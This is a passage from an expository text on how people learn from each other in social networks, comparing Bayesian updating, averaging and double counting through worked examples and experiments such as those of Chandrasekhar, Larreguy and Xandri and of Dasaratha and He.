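These agents also ignore how their partners select what to pass on, so it is misleading to describe them as perfect processors of information. Suppose Cleo has seen six blue chips and four red ones, so she is 84 per cent sure of the blue bag. If she can pass on ten chips, the simulation's rule has her pass on all six blue chips but only two red ones. A listener who starts from even odds and takes these eight chips at face value becomes 97 per cent sure, more than Cleo herself. A careful Bayesian who knew the rule would allow for the missing red chips.

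### Evidence that links two questions

Danenberg shows that Bayesians who see the same evidence and fully trust it can still move apart on every issue at once, but only if the evidence is about how the issues are connected. Suppose Ann and Ben are each wondering whether the liberal or the conservative policy is better on the economy and on immigration.

| Best policies | Ann before | Ann after | Ben before | Ben after |
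|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal on both | 3/8 | 3/4 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| Liberal on one, conservative on the other | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Conservative on both | 1/8 | 1/4 | 3/8 | 3/4 |

Ann and Ben then learn that the liberal policy is best on both issues or on neither. They both rule out the mixed combinations and double the probabilities of the other two. Ann's probability that the liberal policy is best rises from 0.625 to 0.75 on each issue, while Ben's falls from 0.375 to 0.25.

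More evidence of the same kind would not bring their views back together, because it can't show which of the two remaining combinations is right. Danenberg proves that, with two issues and two options on each, this is essentially the only kind of public evidence that can make people's views diverge permanently on both.

Ann and Ben also disagree less than it seems, because although they have moved apart on each issue separately, each is now more confident that the conservative policy is best on both issues. Danenberg proves that Bayesians cannot diverge in some stronger senses that take account of such combinations. The example also depends on Ann and Ben having different priors, whereas Aumann's theorem requires a shared one.

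### Polarisation that people can see coming

Bayesians can polarise, but that doesn't show that actual polarisation is Bayesian. The philosopher Dorst objects in *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian* that people can often predict how their own opinions will change. A Bayesian can't expect their opinion to move in a particular direction, as the argument against averaging showed.

Dorst imagines Nathan, who has no political opinions but is about to form some. He gives a probability of 0.5 each to the claims that abortion is wrong and that guns increase safety. He sees no connection between them, so he also gives 0.5 to the statement that they are either both true or both false. But he knows that most people end up accepting both or rejecting both. Suppose he thinks there is at least a 40 per cent chance that he will become a Republican who is at least 70 per cent sure that both are true,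 and the same chance that he will become a Democrat who is at least 70 per cent sure that both are false. His expected future probability for the statement is then at least 0.8 × 0.7, or 0.56, and a Bayesian with the same expectations would already give it at least that probability.

Nathan could avoid this particular inconsistency by starting with a higher probability that the claims go together. Dorst's general argument covers that case too. Covariance measures how strongly two things vary together, and for any Bayesian:

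current covariance of the claims = expected future covariance + covariance of the future opinions

If Nathan expects his opinions on the two issues to move together, the last term is positive. He must then expect that he will later see the two claims as less positively connected than he does now. If he sees no connection today, he must expect that he will later think guns are *less* likely to increase safety if abortion is wrong. Dorst finds it bizarre to suppose that anyone entering politics expects this.

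The objection counts against using Danenberg's result to explain a trend that people can foresee. It doesn't refute the result itself, in which nobody could foresee the evidence. Before Ann and Ben learned that the issues go together, both thought they were equally likely to learn the opposite, which would have put them both at 0.5 on each issue and ended their disagreement.

This rule applies only to people who know how political opinions cluster and expect to follow the pattern themselves. Someone who drifts into a party's opinions without foreseeing it hasn't broken the rule. Dorst argues that people like Nathan can still rationally expect their opinions to shift in a particular direction if they are rightly unsure which opinions are rational. Standard Bayesian models leave out this kind of uncertainty.

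## Experiments on whole groups

Careful Bayesians, averagers and people who double count should lead a group to different conclusions, so an experimenter should be able to tell them apart by observing a group. Economists usually do this with a version of the bags-of-chips experiment. Each member of a network privately draws one ball, guesses which bag it came from, sees the neighbours' guesses and guesses again, often for several rounds.

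Chandrasekhar, Larreguy and Xandri (2020), in *Testing Models of Social Learning on Networks*, ran such an experiment with groups of seven. One bag held five yellow balls and two blue, and the other held two yellow and five blue. Participants could say only "yellow" or "blue", which turns the DeGroot rule into majority voting. Each person counts their own last guess along with their neighbours', adopts the more common colour, and keeps their own guess if there is a tie.

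Under both this rule and Bayes' rule, everyone should name the colour of their own ball in the first round and go with the majority of the guesses they have seen in the second. The rules give different answers only from the third round, and only in some networks, so the researchers chose three networks in which the difference would be large.

### Clusters that get stuck

Suppose Ann, Ben and Cleo all hear one another. Cleo also hears Dan, and Dan also hears Eve, Finn and Gus, who hear only him. Ann, Ben and Cleo draw blue balls and the other four draw yellow ones.

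If they follow the majority, nobody ever changes their guess. Cleo counts three blues, including her own, against Dan's yellow, and Ann and Ben hear only "blue". All three keep guessing blue, although most of the balls were yellow.

Careful Bayesians would escape, but only by paying attention to guesses that *don't* change:

- When Dan repeats "yellow" in the second round, Cleo can infer that at least two of his three other neighbours drew yellow. This isn't quite enough to outweigh the three blue balls she knows about. She gives the yellow bag a probability of 0.39 and says "blue" in the third round.
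- From that guess, Dan can infer that Ann and Ben both drew blue, because Cleo would have switched if either had drawn yellow. If only two of Eve, Finn and Gus had drawn yellow, Dan would now know of four blues and three yellows, and he would switch.
- Dan says "yellow" again in the fourth round, so Cleo knows that all three drew yellow. She switches in the fifth round, and Ann and Ben follow her in the sixth.

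Chandrasekhar and colleagues define a clan as a group, like Ann, Ben and Cleo, in which each member has at least as many links inside the group as outside it. Once majority-followers in a clan agree, they never change their answer, because each member's own guess and those of neighbours inside the clan outnumber the guesses from outside. The researchers also simulated majority-following on the real social networks of 75 Indian villages, with first signals that were right 60 per cent of the time. On average, between 20 and 25 per cent of the villagers got stuck on the wrong answer, and in the worst village more than 45 per cent did.

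### Villagers and students

The experiment ran twice, in 2011 with 665 people from 19 villages in the Indian state of Karnataka, and in 2017 with 350 undergraduates at ITAM, a highly ranked university in Mexico City. Each group of seven played one game on each of the three networks. Participants saw a drawing of the whole network and kept a record of their neighbours' earlier guesses, so they didn't have to rely on memory. Games ended at random, after six rounds on average.

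The table shows how often participants did four things that nobody would do in a group of careful Bayesians.

| Behaviour | Villagers | Students |
|---|---|---|
| A clan stays with a wrong guess that Bayesians would have abandoned | 94.6% | 30.3% |
| A person fails to copy a better-informed neighbour | 82.9% | 54.5% |
| A person reacts to a neighbour who can't have learned anything new | 93.1% | 61.4% |
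| A person could have worked out the majority of the balls, but still changes their guess as an averager would | 94.5% | 60.0% |

The first two rows are weaker evidence against Bayesian updating than the last two. They depend on the assumption that everyone is Bayesian and knows that everyone else is too, and a Bayesian who suspected that the neighbours were following the majority might have good reason not to copy them. The behaviour in the last two rows is a mistake for a Bayesian in the researchers' model whatever rule the neighbours follow.

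The rule about copying also needed a correction. Chandrasekhar and colleagues had stated that people should copy any neighbour who hears everyone they hear and at least one other person. Agranov, Gillen and Persitz (2024), in *A Comment on "Testing Models of Social Learning on Networks"*, showed that this neighbour must also be better informed than all the copier's other neighbours, because news might otherwise reach the copier sooner by another route. The correction affects one position in one of the three networks and leaves the published results unchanged.

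To estimate how many participants were Bayesian, Chandrasekhar and colleagues assumed that everyone was either a Bayesian or an averager, and that the Bayesians knew the proportions but not which type each person was. Both types should follow the majority in the second round, so the researchers first counted how often people failed to do so and treated these failures as mistakes. Villagers made mistakes 12.9 per cent of the time and students 13.4 per cent.

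Seven people can be divided into two types in 128 ways. For each division, the model predicts a sequence of guesses from the balls the group drew, and every actual guess that differs from the prediction counts as a slip. The researchers then estimated the share of Bayesians by finding the value that made the recorded guesses most probable. The estimate was 10 per cent for the villagers (standard error 13 percentage points) and 50 per cent for the students (standard error 18 percentage points).

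These estimates are rough. The villagers' share could easily be zero, and the students' could plausibly be anything from 14 to 86 per cent. The two shares are only about 1.8 standard errors apart, which isn't firm evidence that the samples differ. The samples differ much more clearly in how often clans got stuck, by more than four standard errors.

Education is the most obvious explanation for that difference. The students were mainly studying economics and political science, so many had probably seen similar problems before. But the two experiments also took place in different countries, six years apart, and neither assigned people to more or less schooling. Low motivation is unlikely to explain the villagers' results, because a correct guess and the participation fee together earned them nearly a day's wage.

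The Bayesians in this model also reason perfectly about what their neighbours must have seen, but assume that nobody makes mistakes, although real participants made them about one time in eight. By the fourth round, in 58 per cent of sessions, at least one participant had seen guesses that such a Bayesian would have thought impossible. The researchers wanted to model Bayesians who allow for mistakes, but estimated that the calculation would take about 377 million years. A sensible participant who allowed for mistakes would fit neither type, so the low share of Bayesians among villagers is mainly evidence against a very demanding form of Bayesian reasoning.

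### More neighbours, smaller gains

Another way to detect double counting is to vary how many earlier guesses each participant sees. Dasaratha and He (2019) recruited 1,040 online workers for *An Experiment on Network Density and Sequential Learning* and arranged them in queues of 40. Each person in a queue guessed once which of two equally likely states was the true one. Everyone had a private signal, which alone was enough to be right 69 per cent of the time, and also saw some of the earlier guesses. The chance of seeing each predecessor's guess was 25 per cent in 130 sparse networks and 75 per cent in 130 dense ones.

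The last eight people in each queue were right 77.9 per cent of the time in the sparse networks and 73.3 per cent in the dense ones. Dasaratha and He report these as gains of 12.6 and 5.7 per cent over relying on the private signal alone (the second works out nearer 6 per cent). The gain was about half as large in the dense networks, where people could see three times as many guesses.

Double counting explains this well. In a dense network, the first few guesses reach almost everyone directly, and then again through the people they have influenced. If those guesses are wrong, people who double count them can lead the whole queue to the wrong answer. In a simulation of people who reason this way, the fortieth person was right 88 per cent of the time in sparse networks and 78 per cent in dense ones. By contrast, careful Bayesians in a dense network would be right at least 96.8 per cent of the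 time by the thirty-third person, so a sparse network could hardly do better.

Among the last eight, people went against their own signals almost equally often in both kinds of network, 138 times in the sparse ones and 136 in the dense ones, so participants in dense networks weren't simply ignoring one another. When people went against their own signals, they were right 82 per cent of the time in the sparse networks and 71 per cent in the dense ones.

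A second experiment removed the repetition. The first 32 people in each queue saw only their own signals, so their guesses were independent, and the last eight saw some of those 32 guesses. Seeing more guesses now improved accuracy, from 68.2 per cent for people with a 25 per cent chance of seeing each guess to 72.5 per cent for those with a 75 per cent chance. Neither experiment is overwhelming statistical evidence on its own (the p-values are 0.024 and 0.039), but Dasaratha and He registered both tests in advance, and few explanations other than double counting predict that the effect of seeing more guesses will reverse between the two experiments.

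The simulated people who double count in this study use Bayes' rule rather than averaging, but they falsely assume that each earlier guess came from a private signal alone. The results are therefore strong evidence that people double count, though they don't help much to show whether people multiply or average.

### Knowing who hears whom

In *Quasi-Bayesian Observational Learning*, Neri (2014) reports an experiment, conducted with Manuel Mueller-Frank, that tested the same false assumption in groups that guess repeatedly. People in networks of five or seven received signals that were right two times in three. They knew who their neighbours were but not how the rest of the network was connected. The results were strong evidence that people treat each guess they see as though it rested only on the guesser's own signal.

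People who don't know the network can't trace who influenced whom, so they have little choice in how they learn from their neighbours. In *Experiments on Belief Formation in Networks*, Grimm and Mengel (2020) therefore varied what participants knew about the network. They placed seven people in a star, a circle or a kite, and gave each a signal that was right with probability 4/7. Some participants knew only their own neighbours, some also knew how many links people had, and some saw the whole network.

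This information changed how many guesses were correct, which shouldn't happen if people just follow the majority of their neighbours. Majority-following still matched more individual guesses than Bayesian updating did. Each rule correctly predicted only about 25 to 30 per cent of the beliefs on which groups agreed.

Grimm and Mengel got a better fit from a rule between the two standard ones. It has people give more weight to their own signal, and less to their neighbours' guesses, when many of their neighbours are linked to one another. This is a crude correction for double counting, and it fits within Anderson's theory as a lower weight on those neighbours' reports. The rule also outperformed both standard rules in two further networks.

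People may do better still when they can talk freely. In *Treasure Hunt*, a field experiment from 2015, Mobius, Phan and Szeidl compared a model of naive learners with a model of learners who "tag" information by passing on where it came from. The tagging model fitted their data better. Participants in laboratory experiments who can say only "yellow" or "blue" can't explain where they got their information, so these experiments may exaggerate how much people double count in conversation.

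Which model fits best also depends on the size of the group. Choi, Gale and Kariv found that a Bayesian model with some random error fitted people's guesses well in networks of three, where there is very little information to trace. A later study of 40-person networks found that a model in which people follow the majority fitted much better than a Bayesian one.

### Holding on to one's own guess

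Researchers usually compare Bayesian updating with averaging, but both can be wrong. In *Behavioral and Structural Barriers to Information Aggregation in Networks*, Agranov, Gillen and Persitz (2026) ran 410 games in seven networks of 18 people, with signals that were right 70 per cent of the time. A game normally ended once nobody had changed their guess for three rounds.

In the complete network, the simplest of these, everyone sees all the first guesses, so Bayesians and majority-followers should all choose the majority colour in the second round. Participants already in the majority nearly always stayed there, but only 62 per cent of those in the minority switched. No mixture of Bayesians and majority-followers can explain this, because both types should have switched.

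In the other networks, the share of minority members who switched ranged from 35 to 58 per cent. People were also reluctant to copy a better-informed neighbour who disagreed with them. They copied such a neighbour between 21 and 60 per cent of the time.

Distrust may explain some of this reluctance. In one network, a central "gatekeeper" saw everyone's guesses, and the others should have copied that person's second guess. But gatekeepers too tended to stick with their own colour. Agranov and colleagues then ran new sessions in which the gatekeeper received no private signal, and they told everyone so. This eliminated more than 70 per cent of the errors made by gatekeepers who had started in the minority, and the others copied the gatekeeper more often.

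This suggests another reading of the Indian results. Chandrasekhar and colleagues treated failures to follow the majority in the second round as random slips, but Agranov and colleagues found such failures mostly among people whose first guess was in the minority. A clan of stubborn people would also stay with a wrong answer, even if nobody in it counted votes. Stubbornness can't be the whole explanation, though, since the villagers changed their guesses in many of the cases where averaging required a change.

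Pérez, Zamora and Eguíluz (2016), in *Collective Intelligence*, found a similar attachment in a game where groups of 20 and 17 volunteers tried to work out a code of ten positions, each red, blue or yellow. Each player had seen three of the positions and could see the proposals of four neighbours. Pérez and colleagues fitted a formula based on Bayes' rule to the players' changes and concluded that it described their behaviour well. In the fitted formula, a player's current colour counts about as much as three neighbours who agree on another. The players finished with an average of 8.3 positions right, but simulated players who followed the majority did better.

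*Individual Belief Revision Dynamics in a Group Context* (Volzhanin, Hahn and colleagues, 2015) analysed data that Jönsson, Hahn and Olsson had collected from 38 students at Lund University, in groups of 7 to 13. The students estimated percentages, such as the share of Sweden covered by farmland. They answered each question eight times, and from the second round on they saw the latest answers of two to five neighbours in a small-world network. The table shows how far each rule's predictions were from the students' next answers.

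| Rule | Average error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Keep the same answer | 5.85 |
| Drop the answer furthest from one's own, then average the rest | 6.41 |
| Take the median | 6.92 |
| Move halfway to the neighbours' average | 6.97 |
| Average all answers, counting one's own twice | 7.63 |
| Drop the answer furthest from the group's average, then average the rest | 7.76 |

The best rule predicted no change at all, which is consistent with averaging if students gave their neighbours' answers little weight. Suppose a student says 20, her three neighbours average 40, and she gives their average a weight of one tenth, so she moves to 22. Predicting no change is off by 2 points, while a rule that averages all four answers and counts hers twice predicts 32 and is off by 10. Anderson would have estimated the weights from the students' answers, whereas these rules fixed them in advance.

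However, fixed weights of any size would probably have failed, because the averaging rules predicted too much change in the first revision and too little in the second. It was as though students gave their neighbours' opinions more weight after hearing them twice. This is a problem for the DeGroot rule but not for Anderson's account of a single judgment.

### What a yes-or-no guess hides

Yes-or-no guesses also hide the difference between averaging and multiplying. Suppose a participant in the seven-person experiment wrongly assumes that every guess comes from a fresh ball and then applies Bayes' rule. Each "yellow" multiplies the odds of the yellow bag by 2.5 and each "blue" divides them by 2.5, so the participant favours whichever colour has been guessed more often, just as a majority-follower does. The 90 per cent of villagers classed as averagers could therefore all have been multiplying.

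An experimenter could tell the two rules apart by making one colour stronger evidence than the other. Suppose the blue bag contains only blue balls, while half the balls in the yellow bag are yellow. A person who draws yellow knows the answer, and one who draws blue should guess "blue". A single neighbour who says "yellow" on the first guess should convince a naive Bayesian, however many others say "blue", but a majority-follower would side with the others. Mueller-Frank and Neri (2021), in *A general analysis of boundedly rational learning in social networks*, prove that naive Bayesians can be guaranteed to reach the right answer in every connected network only if the task is lopsided like this one. With evenly matched bags, they can fail in any network where two people are more than four links apart.

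Guesses also don't show how sure people are. Suppose Ann, Ben, Cleo and the others draw the same balls but now tell their neighbours their probabilities. The table shows each person's probability for the yellow bag after six exchanges, if averagers give equal weight to their own probability and each one they hear.

| How members revise | Ann and Ben | Cleo | Dan | Eve, Finn and Gus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
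| Average the probabilities | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Multiply the odds, treating every report as new | Almost 0 | Almost 0 | Almost 1 | Almost 1 |
| Careful Bayesian updating | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

In the first two rows, Ann, Ben and Cleo favour blue and the others favour yellow, as they did when they followed the majority. A researcher who recorded only colours could not tell that the averagers are nearly undecided while the multipliers are certain and contradict each other.

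Neither group stays divided. The averagers slowly converge on 0.51, which narrowly favours yellow, and from the eleventh exchange the multipliers are all confident that the bag is blue. The cluster stays stuck permanently only because people report just a colour, which hides small changes of opinion from everyone else. Chandrasekhar and colleagues prove that in large networks, averagers who pass on exact numbers learn the truth under conditions where majority-followers don't. They also show that clusters can still get stuck if people round their beliefs to a few levels, as they often do in conversation.

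The evidence of double counting is more likely to apply to people who share full distributions, because these don't show whose evidence they rest on either. According to Chandrasekhar and colleagues, Corazzini and colleagues also found signs of double counting in networks of four people who could pass on any number they liked. But those participants were estimating the average of the group's first signals, so averaging was correct and the experiment couldn't test whether people would multiply.

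None of these network experiments asked members to report a whole belief distribution after every round. In the seven-person network, a single probability would be enough to give the whole distribution, because there are only two bags. After one exchange, Ann would give the yellow bag a probability of 0.29 if she averages and 0.06 if she multiplies. After three exchanges, she would give it 0.35 if she averages, 0.71 if she is a careful Bayesian, and practically zero if she multiplies and double counts.
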